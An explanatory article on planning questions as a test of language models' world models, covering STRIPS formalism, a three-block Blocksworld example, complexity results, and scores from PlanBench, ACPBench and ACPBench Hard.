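# Do language models track which actions are possible and which states can be reached? Planning questions as a test of world models

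## Actions, preconditions and reachable states: what the questions ask

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the current state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. It works on a planning domain, which is a formal description of a small world that specifies its facts, its actions, when each action is possible and what each action changes. Such a world might consist of trucks and parcels, or of toy blocks on a table.

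Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read the same descriptions and answer questions about which actions are possible now, which action brings the goal nearer, and which facts can never become true. Because the domain is formal, a program can check the answers. Researchers have therefore brought such questions into a wider dispute over whether a language model builds an internal model of the world its text describes or only reproduces patterns in the text.

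How much evidence an answer provides depends on what the question requires, and these questions vary widely in difficulty. Some can be answered by going through a list once, while others are, in their general form, among the hardest problems that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve.

### A planning task in STRIPS form

Most planning research writes tasks in a form that goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a set of open-ended planning questions for language models, defines a STRIPS task as Π = ⟨F, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. F is a finite set of facts, and A is a set of actions. A state is any subset of F, where the facts in the subset are true and all others are false. The initial state is s₀. The goal s⋆ is a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state.

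A is the set of actions. Each action a comes with its preconditions pre(a), which must be true before anyone can take it, its add effects add(a), which become true, and its delete effects del(a), which become false. Two formulas give the whole behaviour of the world:

- a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s
- taking a in s leads to the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Working out that next state is called progression. Any fact the action does not mention stays the same. Deletions happen before additions, so a fact on both lists ends up true, which will matter below.

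A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken. A plan is optimal if it has minimal length. The distance from a state s to the goal, written h\*(s), is the length of an optimal plan from s.

Researchers usually write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL has variables, so one entry covers a whole family of actions. The entry for picking up a block looks like this:

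```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

Filling in every object for every variable turns the PDDL text into the plain sets F and A.

### Three blocks

Blocksworld is the traditional toy domain. A small example has three blocks, A, B and C, a table, and a hand that can hold one block. A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the hand is empty. The domain has five kinds of fact: x is on y, x is on the table, x is clear (nothing is on top of it and it is not in the hand), the hand is holding x, and the hand is empty. With three blocks, that makes 19 facts. Nine of them are "on" facts, because the notation allows a block to be on itself, as in "A on A".

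There are four kinds of action, and 24 actions once the blocks are filled in:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

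Six facts are true at the start: A is on B, B is on the table, C is on the table, A is clear, C is clear, and the hand is empty. Two of the 24 actions are applicable: "unstack A from B" and "pick up C". "Pick up B" fails because A is on B. "Pick up A" also fails, even though A is clear and the hand is empty, because this action is only for blocks on the table.

Progression is just as mechanical. The action "pick up C" deletes the facts "C clear", "C on table" and "hand empty", and adds "holding C". The next state then consists of "A on B", "B on table", "A clear" and "holding C".

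If the goal is "C on A", the shortest plan has two steps: pick up C, then stack it on A. The distance is therefore 2. Picking up C lowers it to 1, while unstacking A raises it to 3, because the hand must release A before it can pick up C and stack it. Both actions are legal, but only picking up C helps. An answer to a next-action question is correct if the action lowers the distance by 1, so that h\*(s) − h\*(t) = 1, where t is the state that follows. Someone who knows every rule of Blocksworld can still get this wrong by not looking ahead.

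A state is reachable if some sequence of applicable actions leads to it, and a fact is reachable if it is true in some reachable state. Nineteen facts have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets, but nearly all of them describe impossible situations, such as a hand that is both empty and full or two blocks that are each on top of the other. Only 22 are reachable from the start. The hand is empty in 13 of these. One has all three blocks on the table, six have a tower of two beside a single block, and six have a tower of three. In the other nine, the hand holds one of the three blocks and the remaining two stand in one of three arrangements. Every move in Blocksworld has a move that undoes it, so any of the 22 states can be reached from any other.

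### Facts that can never hold and actions that can never apply

Of the 19 facts, 16 are true in at least one of those 22 states. The other three, A on A, B on B and C on C, are never true, and a question about fact reachability asks for one of them.

The matching question for actions, called action reachability, is whether a given action can become applicable in any reachable state. Here 18 of the 24 actions can, and the other six are those that stack a block on itself or unstack it from itself. "Unstack A from A" can never apply because it needs the fact "A on A", which is unreachable. "Stack A on A" needs "holding A" and "A clear", and each is reachable on its own, since A is clear at the start and the hand holds A after one step. But the two are never true in the same state, so someone who checked the preconditions one at a time would wrongly conclude that the action is possible.

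In its simplest form, fact reachability concerns one fact, while an action usually has several preconditions that must hold at once. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), the earlier collection of yes/no and multiple-choice questions, describes action reachability as fact reachability over all the preconditions together. Some of its fact questions also concern two facts at once, and it builds impossible cases, for both facts and actions, from pairs of facts that exclude each other. In its ferry domain, for example, the ferry cannot be both empty and carrying a car.

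### What the answers cost to compute

Listing the applicable actions takes little computation, and progression takes even less. To list them, a program looks up each action's preconditions in the current state, which takes at most |F| × |A| checks. For the three blocks that bound is 456, but the actual number is 57 because no action here has more than three preconditions.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan, and so whether its goal can be reached, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved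 it.

One half of the proof shows that the memory suffices. Suppose a program must decide whether state t can be reached from state s in at most N steps. It can try every possible state m as a halfway point, checking whether m can be reached from s and t from m in at most N/2 steps each, and split those checks the same way until only single steps remain. It has to store only one state per level of halving. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so N is below 2^|F| and there are at most about |F| levels. With three blocks that means 19 levels, although the running time would be impractically long.

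To prove hardness, Bylander translates a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, into a planning domain. Each transition of the machine at each square of its tape becomes an action. Finding out whether a plan exists then amounts to finding out how the computation ends, so a fast general method for planning would also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Planning remains this hard even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

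This difficulty also extends to questions about single facts and single actions. Any planning task can be extended with one action whose preconditions are the goal facts and whose only effect is a new fact. The new action and the new fact are then reachable exactly when the original task has a plan. Naming an optimal next action is no easier, since anyone who could always do so could build an optimal plan by repeating it from state to state.

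These results describe the worst case over everything STRIPS can express, and particular domains are often much easier. Bylander points out that a slightly modified Blocksworld belongs to a class of problems with an efficient algorithm, which in this case puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and other researchers have shown that it is NP-hard in Blocksworld. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) notes that most benchmark domains in planning are NP-complete or easier, and that many planning researchers therefore consider the PSPACE results irrelevant. For judging a language model, the worst case matters only for how far an ability could extend to larger problems. It does not excuse a mistake on three blocks, which have only 22 possible states, few enough to write out by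 hand.

### Proving that something can happen, and that it cannot

The plan "pick up C, stack C on A" shows that C can be on A, because anyone who doubts it can carry out the steps and check the result. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) describes a plan as its own witness in this sense. Validators, which are programs that check an answer or a plan against the formal description, test each action's preconditions, apply its effects, and compare the last state with the goal.

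Failed attempts to reach a state where A is on A do not prove that "A is never on A". A proof has to cover every reachable state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the problem description.

One can prove that a goal is unreachable without listing every reachable state. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) does this with inductive sets, which are sets of states that no action leads out of. If such a set contains the initial state and no goal state, the goal is unreachable. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, a shorter account of the same work by the same authors, illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes but cannot pull them. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so the box can never reach a goal square elsewhere.

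The same method proves that "stack A on A" never becomes applicable. Consider all states that meet these conditions: the hand is either empty or holding exactly one block, no block is both in the hand and clear, and no block is on itself. The initial state is one of them. Now go through the actions:

- Picking up x requires an empty hand, so x becomes the only block in it, and x stops being clear.
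- Putting down x leaves the hand empty.
- Stacking x on y requires x in the hand and y clear. No block is both, so x and y are different blocks, and no block ends up on itself.
- Unstacking x from y requires x to be on y, so again they are different blocks. The hand takes x, and x stops being clear while y becomes clear.

No action leads out of the set, so "holding A" and "A clear" are never true together, and "A on A" never becomes true. The proof needs the condition that no block is on itself, even though the question was about something else. If A could be on A, unstacking it from itself would delete "A clear" and then add it back, because additions are applied after deletions. The hand would then be holding a clear block.

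This proof is short because Blocksworld is orderly, and someone still had to find the right conditions. Every unreachable goal has some inductive set, even if it is only the set of all reachable states, but the description of that set may be enormous. Eriksson and colleagues tested the method on 702 unsolvable tasks. With one of their two search methods, the planner recognised 212 tasks as unsolvable and wrote certificates for 136 of them within its time and memory limits. A separate checker confirmed 123 of those certificates.

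The shortest plan can be exponentially long, and proving that a state is reachable is then as unwieldy as proving that one is unreachable. The difference between the two is greatest when plans stay short. Planning is then in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that are quick to check. If every no answer also had such a proof, NP would be closed under swapping yes and no, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

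A language model can determine that a fact is reachable by happening to find one sequence of actions that leads to it. To determine that a fact is unreachable, it must search every reachable state, find an invariant like the one above, or recognise a pattern from its training. If the model answers only "never", we can't tell which of these methods it used.

### Delete relaxation

Planners need quick estimates of what is reachable, and they usually get them through delete relaxation, which empties every action's delete list and leaves everything else the same, so that actions never make anything false. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner that uses this method to estimate the distance to the goal from each state it meets.

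Without deletions, the set of true facts can only grow, so it is easy to compute which facts are reachable. A planner applies every applicable action at once, keeps all the new facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Eriksson and colleagues say this takes time linear in the size of the task. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, according to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), so planners settle for a reasonably short one.

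For the three blocks, six facts are true at the start. In the first round, "unstack A from B" and "pick up C" add "holding A", "holding C" and "B clear". "A clear" was already true and nothing has removed it, so "holding A" and "A clear" are both on the list in the second round. These are the preconditions of "stack A on A", so "A on A" is added, along with six other facts. A third round adds "B on A", "B on B" and "B on C". All 19 facts are now on the list, so delete relaxation has not excluded any of the three impossible ones.

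Delete relaxation errs only by counting some unreachable facts as reachable, so any fact it cannot reach is certainly unreachable. Any real plan is also a relaxed plan, so if no relaxed plan exists, no real plan does either. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) uses this to discard states from which the goal cannot be reached. Looking at pairs of facts instead of single facts fixes the error in the Blocksworld case, because it shows that "holding A" and "A clear" cannot both be true, but it takes more computation. Larger groups of facts would catch more cases but require still more computation.

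A language model could behave like the relaxation, accurately tracking what actions make true but forgetting what they make false. On these three blocks, it would judge 16 of 19 facts and 18 of 24 actions correctly. It would make errors only where deletions matter, so a set of questions with few such cases could make it look competent.

### Answering at once and answering in steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A model can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which become part of its input. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

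Reachability should be harder than checking preconditions for a model with a fixed number of layers. The preconditions of 24 actions can be checked in parallel because no check depends on another, but a path through states has to be followed in order because each state depends on the one before. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews the result that a transformer of bounded depth, without a chain of thought, can do roughly what circuits in the class TC⁰ can do, which are circuits of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers. The paper takes this as evidence that such a model cannot directly decide whether two points in a given graph are connected. Reachability in a planning domain is the same problem, except that the prompt does not include the graph, so the model has to generate it from the rules.

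Transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed to write more intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unbounded. If PSPACE is larger than polynomial time, as almost everyone expects, then no chain of thought of polynomial length can decide reachability in every domain.

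These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish whether training would produce those weights, and the limits may not affect performance on small problems.

### Two senses of "world model"

People often mean different things when they say a language model has a world model. In the behavioural sense, it has one if its outputs agree with the true rules and states of the domain. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a world model as a set of states and a mapping that assigns a state to each input. Data fit the world model if the output depends only on the input's state. In the three-block example, a prompt that ends with "pick up C, put down C" describes the same state as one in which no actions have been taken. A model is therefore not tracking states if its answers about which actions are applicable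 now, or which states are reachable, differ between the two prompts.

In the representational sense, the claim is that the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer, encode the true state and rules. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use this sense and insist on distinguishing it from performance. Their example is a program that predicts the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They see little use in saying that this program has a model of the game. A network could also, at least in principle, encode the state correctly and then fail to use it.

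Their definition splits the network in two. The world is in some state w. An observation function α turns w into an input, here the text of a prompt, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the text into activations f₁(α(w)). The activations contain a world model if a simple function g recovers from them some meaningful description φ(w) of the world:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g has to be simple because an arbitrarily complicated one could compute the property itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. The common choice is a linear probe, a classifier trained to read a property from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. To look for the fact "A clear", a researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each with whether A is clear in the state described, fits the weights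 on some of the prompts and tests them on the rest.

A probe can succeed without showing that the model tracks the state. If the prompt contains the words "A is clear", the probe may simply be recovering them. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. A better test would probe for "A is clear" after a prompt that lists A as clear in the initial state and then reports that someone has picked up C and stacked it on A. A is no longer clear, so to get this right, either the model or the probe must work out how the actions changed the state.

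A model may not use a fact that a probe can read from its activations. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads "A not clear" instead of "A clear", then check whether the model's answers change to match. Li and colleagues limit their definition to states and leave the effects of actions for later work. This is a gap for planning, because knowing where the blocks are is not enough to know which moves are possible or where they lead.

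## Yes/no and multiple-choice questions: ACPBench and earlier tests

The first planning tests for language models mostly asked for complete plans. A validator can mark a plan right or wrong, but a wrong plan shows little about why the model failed. The model may have misread a precondition, lost track of the state, or known every legal move but chosen badly. Researchers therefore began to test these abilities separately, often with yes/no or multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark the answers without interpreting free text.

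### From whole plans to single steps

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) has about 26,250 prompts from two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes move packages. The benchmark also includes obfuscated versions, which keep a domain's rules but replace its names with misleading words or random strings. Some of its eight kinds of task already test individual steps and states as well as whole plans. In plan verification, the model must judge whether a given plan is valid and, if a step is impossible, name the first such step and an unmet precondition. In another task, the model reads a state and a legal sequence of actions and writes out the resulting state.

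In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 wrote a correct plan for 206 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, verified 352 of 600 plans correctly, and gave the right final state in only 191 of 600 cases. The last result is surprising because working out the final state is just repeated progression and needs no search. However, partly correct states received no credit, so a single forgotten fact made the whole answer wrong. Reasoning models have since done much better on this benchmark.

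TRAC (He et al., 2023) is a set of about 15,000 true/false questions on Blocksworld alone. One of its four tasks is to judge whether a sequence of actions is possible, and another is to judge whether a fact holds after the sequence. The sequences have at most three actions and the worlds at most five objects, so there is little state to track.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) uses eight domains from the International Planning Competition and sequences of up to 19 actions. Its executability questions ask for either the first inapplicable action in a sequence or all the actions that are applicable at the end. Other questions ask which facts hold after the sequence or what one more action would change. The questions come in true/false and free-answer versions.

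After one action, GPT-4o got 93% of the true/false executability questions right but only 27% of the free-answer ones. A language model graded the free answers, which adds some error. After 19 actions, GPT-4o's true/false score fell to 67%, where chance is 50%. Yet its true/false score on facts about a particular object stayed above 90% at every length, so the model had not simply lost track of the state. Finding the first illegal step in a long sequence requires checking each step's preconditions in turn, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

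Handa and colleagues also added indirect effects to the domains. In their Blocksworld, a block is "stable" when it is on the table with nothing on top of it. Stacking something on it makes it unstable, although the description of stacking never mentions stability. GPT-4o answered none of the free-answer questions about such facts correctly, and it often left the new facts out of its answers. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was repeating effects it had memorised from the public versions of these domains. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 18%, but judging by the reported standard errors, that was seven questions out of 38.

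### How ACPBench makes its questions

At about the same time, in October 2024, Kokel and colleagues released ACPBench, which covers more domains and more of the steps in planning. Four of its seven tasks are applicability, progression, reachability and action reachability. The other three concern plans:

- Validation: does a given sequence of actions reach the goal, and if not, why not?
- Justification: can one drop an action, or two neighbouring actions, from a plan and still reach the goal?
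- Landmarks: is a given fact a landmark, meaning that it must become true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal?

Eleven of the 13 domains are standard in planning research. The other two are ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and Swap, a new domain in which people exchange possessions. Five researchers wrote templates that turn the PDDL into English. The test set has ten questions per domain for each task and format, so each score is based on about 130 questions. A score near 60% therefore has a standard error of roughly four percentage points.

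In one applicability question from Swap, Zoe has the guitar, Dave has the ice skates, and the task is to say whether the action "trade guitar of zoe for iceskates of dave" is applicable. It is, and a program can establish this by checking the action's preconditions.

Reachability questions take more care to build, because no fast method settles every case. Kokel and colleagues get facts that are certainly reachable by running a sequence of actions and taking facts from the final state. For unreachable ones, they use cases that quick methods can prove: facts that even delete relaxation does not reach, pairs of facts that exclude each other, and false facts that no action can change, such as a car being a location. The answers are therefore provably correct, but the test leaves out impossibilities that need a long proof.

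One of their multiple-choice questions shows how much this matters. A ferry carries cars between locations. Which of these can hold in a reachable state?

- A. The ferry is at c9, and car c6 is at l2.
- B. The ferry is at l0, and the ferry is at l2.
- C. Car l2 is on the ferry, and car c4 is at l0.
- D. The ferry is empty, and car c5 is at l1.

The answer is D, but someone could find it without following any actions. Options A and C are impossible because c9 is a car and l2 is a location, and B puts the ferry in two places at once. The paper's example for action reachability is even easier, because each of the three wrong options has a car's name where a location should be.

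### Scores by task

Kokel and colleagues tested 22 language models and two versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them on yes/no questions and on questions with four options. Guessing would average 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the others. Each model received two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

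| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 73 / 49 | 95 / 87 | 97 / 89 | 93 / 95 |
| Progression | 73 / 56 | 93 / 94 | 95 / 90 | 98 / 96 |
| Reachability | 55 / 41 | 59 / 81 | 79 / 77 | 87 / 86 |
| Action reachability | 64 / 37 | 65 / 65 | 58 / 53 | 73 / 85 |
| Validation | 52 / 49 | 77 / 63 | 62 / 54 | 90 / 63 |
| Justification | 58 / 32 | 90 / 87 | 88 / 81 | 88 / 89 |
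| Landmarks | 57 / 44 | 83 / 65 | 95 / 79 | 98 / 96 |
| Mean | 62 / 44 | 80 / 77 | 82 / 75 | 90 / 87 |

All of these models are from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the pattern across tasks matters more than the scores themselves. The large models did well on the two tasks that involve a single step. They did worst on validation and action reachability, where GPT-4o's 58% on yes/no questions is barely distinguishable from guessing. Worst-case difficulty predicts the other scores poorly. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard in general, yet o1-preview got nearly all of these questions right. As with reachability, the landmarks in the test are ones that an efficient method can find.

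The reachability scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, with no examples or instruction to reason, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 59% to 85% on yes/no reachability, and GPT-4o mini rose from 22% to 56% on multiple-choice action reachability. GPT-4o mini's 22% is worse than guessing, which suggests a cause other than ignorance of the domain. Some answers may have hit the 1,024-token limit that Kokel and colleagues set for every model except o1. The bare question can also lower scores, as it did for GPT-4o, which fell from 97% to 68% on yes/no applicability. One low score in the table is therefore not enough to conclude that a model lacks an ability.

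### Why o1 seemed to gain only on multiple choice

Kokel and colleagues report that o1 brought notable gains on multiple-choice questions but none on yes/no questions. Based on its answers, they explain the difference by suggesting that o1 seems to examine each option in turn before picking one. A yes/no question has no options to compare. On multiple-choice questions, o1-preview also wrote an average of 5,705 tokens, more than five times as many as the other models could use.

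The finding depends on the comparison. Kokel and colleagues compared o1-preview with the best other model on each task. Averaged over the seven tasks, those best scores are 87% on yes/no questions and 80% on multiple choice, and o1-preview leads by about 3 and 7 points respectively. It leads GPT-4o alone by 8 points on yes/no questions and 13 on multiple choice.

The two formats also leave different amounts of room for a gain, because guessing fills more of the yes/no scale. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Then

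accuracy = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

By this rough measure, GPT-4o scored 64% on the yes/no questions and 66% on the multiple-choice ones, while o1-preview scored 79% and 83%. The gains are nearly equal, at 15 and 17 points. Against the composite, the gains are about 5 and 10 points, so some of the difference between the two formats remains.

The validation results contradict the finding. Given the same prompt, o1-preview beat the best of the 22 ordinary language models by 11 points on yes/no questions but did no better than Llama 3.1 405B on multiple choice. The multiple-choice questions always offer the same four options: the sequence is "not valid" (some step is not a proper action of the domain), it is "not applicable" (a proper action has an unmet precondition), it is applicable but misses the goal, or it is a plan. A model could easily identify that a sequence fails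 and still choose the wrong one of the first two options.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

When a question supplies the candidates, a right answer shows that the model can judge them, or at least tell the right one from the others, but not that it could come up with the answer itself. In the three-block world, a yes/no question about "pick up C" takes three look-ups. To list the applicable actions, a model must think of the candidates and pick out the two that apply from all 24. In ActionReasoningBench, GPT-4o scored 93% on yes/no questions and 27% when it had to produce the answer. Kokel and colleagues later removed the options from their questions in ACPBench Hard.

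Multiple choice can make even the judging easier. The model only has to find the correct option more plausible than the other three, and it may do so by noticing that those are malformed. With a yes/no question, it has to draw the line between possible and impossible. Llama 3.1 405B's reachability scores in the table, 59% on yes/no and 81% on multiple choice, fit this account, but it scored 85% with the bare question, so the format was not the only cause.

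Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned Granite 8B, a small model that had scored close to chance, by training it further on questions from eight of the domains. On new problems from those domains, it then scored 96% on yes/no questions and 93% on multiple choice. On the five domains left out of the training, it scored 81% and 71%, up from 45% and 17%.

What the model learned carried over unevenly to unseen domains. Its multiple-choice scores on landmarks were about as good in the unseen domains (92%) as in the familiar ones (90%), but its scores on reachability fell from 99% in the familiar domains to 56% in the unseen ones. A model that had learned to derive reachability from the rules in the prompt should not lose so much when the rules change. It seems more likely that training taught it which kinds of fact are impossible in the eight familiar domains.

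On PlanBench problems that require writing a whole plan, the same model's score rose from 24 to 44 in Blocksworld but only from 14 to 15 in Logistics. Training had included both domains, and the model now answered more than nine in ten of the multiple-choice questions about Logistics correctly.

### Domains that no model has read

Most of these benchmarks reuse planning-competition domains that have been public for years. Chatbots now often reproduce the whole Blocksworld domain without being asked. A model may therefore answer from memory even when the prompt gives all the domain's rules.

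*ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 hand-written domains. The models first had to write a domain's actions in PDDL from an English description. The better ones almost always produced a file that a planning program could read, at least for the easy and medium domains. To check the content, Tantakoun and colleagues generated plans from the model's version and from the true one, and counted the two as equivalent only if every plan from either version was also valid in the other. No model achieved this in more than 5 of 16 domains.

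That figure is a harsh measure, because the best result came from prompts that gave only the names and parameters of the actions, so the model had to guess the preconditions the author had in mind. Still, in the hardest domains the most common error was a version that allowed too much. Plans from the true domain worked in the model's version, but plans from the model's version failed in the true domain. The models also specified effects more accurately than preconditions.

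The second part of ALPSBench avoids the guesswork, since the prompt contains both a description of the domain and a PDDL action that may be faulty. It has 360 questions on eight of the domains, in yes/no, multiple-choice and open form. Missing conditions and effects were harder to spot than superfluous ones. Without worked examples, the models averaged 71% on yes/no questions about missing items and 83% on those about superfluous items. When they had to name the missing item, they scored 45%.

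In their yes/no answers, the nine models together also wrongly flagged 189 of 648 sound actions as faulty, but missed only 50 of 432 faulty ones. A test made up mostly of faulty actions would have made the models look better at telling sound actions from faulty ones than they are.

Tantakoun and colleagues did not ask the same questions about familiar domains, so it is harder to tell how much memorization had inflated the older scores. ACPBench offers a small comparison. GPT-4o scored 94% on yes/no questions and 83% on multiple choice in Swap, a new domain, compared with 87% and 76% in Blocksworld, the most familiar one. But Swap has only one kind of action, so it is also about as simple as a domain can be. PlanBench's obfuscated domains are a cleaner test because only the names change and the rules stay the same.

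## Open questions: ACPBench Hard

ACPBench Hard uses the same 13 domains as ACPBench but gives no answer options. Kokel and colleagues point out that a planning program has to generate candidates itself rather than judge a short list of them. Their questions therefore require answers that a planner works out at each step, such as every action that is currently possible or an action that brings the goal nearer. A model that answered reliably could do part of a planner's work, or replace the planner by choosing one action after another.

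ACPBench Hard has 1,040 questions, 130 for each of eight tasks, with ten per domain in each task. Seven of the tasks come from ACPBench, and the eighth, next action, is new. Kokel and colleagues released the set in March 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They tested 16 models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models than today's.

### What the model reads

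Each prompt describes a domain and its current state in English. In one applicability question, a ferry is at location l0 with car c2 on board. Seven other cars are waiting at l0 and twelve at l1. The prompt explains that the ferry carries one car at a time and briefly describes three kinds of action: boarding a car, debarking a car and sailing. The model must list every applicable action.

Filling in the cars and locations gives 84 actions: 40 ways to board, 40 ways to debark and 4 ways to sail. Two of them are possible in this state, debarking c2 at l0 and sailing from l0 to l1. None of the waiting cars can board, because the ferry is full.

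The English text of each question leaves out the formal preconditions, which Kokel and colleagues store with the question in PDDL so that a program can check the answer. For example, the PDDL does not allow a ferry to sail from a location to itself, but the English only hints at this by saying that each location is accessible from each other location. A model that adds "sail from l0 to l0" to an otherwise perfect list of actions scores zero. The questions therefore test, in part, whether a model can guess the formal rules from an informal description. A model can guess nearly all of the ferry rules from common sense, but common sense is less useful in the rovers domain, where taking a picture makes the camera lose its calibration, an effect that o1-preview missed.

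The model also sees two worked examples for each task, one from the grid domain (a robot that carries keys through a grid of rooms) and one from Logistics. Kokel and colleagues did not use chain-of-thought prompts, because reasoning models write out their thoughts anyway and such prompts had helped little in ACPBench. An ordinary language model such as GPT-4o could therefore start its list without working anything out first.

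### How a program checks an open answer

Many ACPBench Hard questions have several right answers, so comparing the response with a stored answer is not always enough. For four of the tasks, the validator may have to run a planner.

| Task | What the model must give | How the validator checks it | When it runs a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | all applicable actions | exact match with the stored set | never |
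| Progression | the facts that become true and those that become false | exact match of both lists | never |
| Validation | the position of the first inapplicable action | match with the stored number | never |
| Justification | the given plan with one or two neighbouring actions removed | carries out the shortened plan | never |
| Fact reachability | a fact that can never hold, or "None" | looks for a reachable state where the fact holds | if the fact is not in the stored list |
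| Action reachability | an action that can never apply, or "None" | looks for a reachable state where all its preconditions hold | if stored examples do not settle the answer |
| Landmarks | a fact that every plan must make true, outside the initial state and the goal | looks for a plan that avoids the fact | if the stored lists do not settle it |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal one step nearer | compares the distance before and after | if the stored lists do not settle it |

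Suppose a model answers a fact-reachability question about the three blocks with "A on A", which is not in the stored list. The validator makes "A on A" the goal of a new planning task. A planner that searches all 22 reachable states will not find it, so the answer scores 1. If the model had answered "C on A", the planner would have found the two-step plan and the answer would have scored 0. Confirming a right answer therefore takes more work than refuting a wrong one.

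As in ACPBench, the facts and actions stored as unreachable are ones that quick methods can prove unreachable. The planner also lets a model earn credit for unreachable facts and actions that those methods miss. The answer "None" is right only if every fact, or every action, is reachable. Kokel and colleagues skipped any case where they could neither find something unreachable nor show that everything is reachable.

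To check whether a candidate fact is a landmark, the validator adds a new fact to the task that means "the candidate has not yet been true". The new fact holds at the start, the goal requires it, and every action that makes the candidate true deletes it. Any plan for the altered task is a plan for the original one that never makes the candidate true. If no such plan exists, the candidate is a landmark.

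For the next-action task, the validator first checks the answer against the actions already known to be good or bad. If the answer is a different applicable action, an optimal planner computes the distance to the goal from the current state and from the state the action leads to, and the validator compares the two distances.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, recomputed the benchmark's stored answers to the 390 questions about landmarks and the two kinds of reachability. They found that the benchmark wrongly lists a fact in the grid domain as not being a landmark, so a model that correctly gave this fact would lose a point. A 600-second search did not settle the status of one action in the same domain.

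### Scores by model

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 34B, a code model, represent the five smaller models, which have 8 to 34 billion parameters. DeepSeek R1, o1-mini and o1-preview are reasoning models.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 34B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
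| Applicability | 0 | 2 | 14 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 44 |
| Progression | 40 | 43 | 74 | 78 | 77 | 70 | 89 |
| Fact reachability | 33 | 28 | 26 | 32 | 24 | 60 | 66 |
| Action reachability | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Validation | 13 | 12 | 48 | 62 | 53 | 78 | 26 |
| Justification | 22 | 17 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 44 | 46 |
| Landmarks | 6 | 11 | 15 | 29 | 20 | 38 | 56 |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 48 | 55 | 36 | 64 | 80 |

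None of the five smaller models scored above 2% on applicability or action reachability. Action reachability was also the hardest task for the large models, none of which scored above 13% on it. Applicability was the second hardest for most of them, even though it is among the easiest tasks to compute.

GPT-4o scored much lower on these two tasks without answer options than on ACPBench's yes/no questions, falling from 97% to 25% on applicability and from 58% to 1% on action reachability. Validation was the exception, with 62% on both the open and the yes/no questions. The open validation task is narrower, since the sequence always contains an illegal step and the model never has to check whether it reaches the goal.

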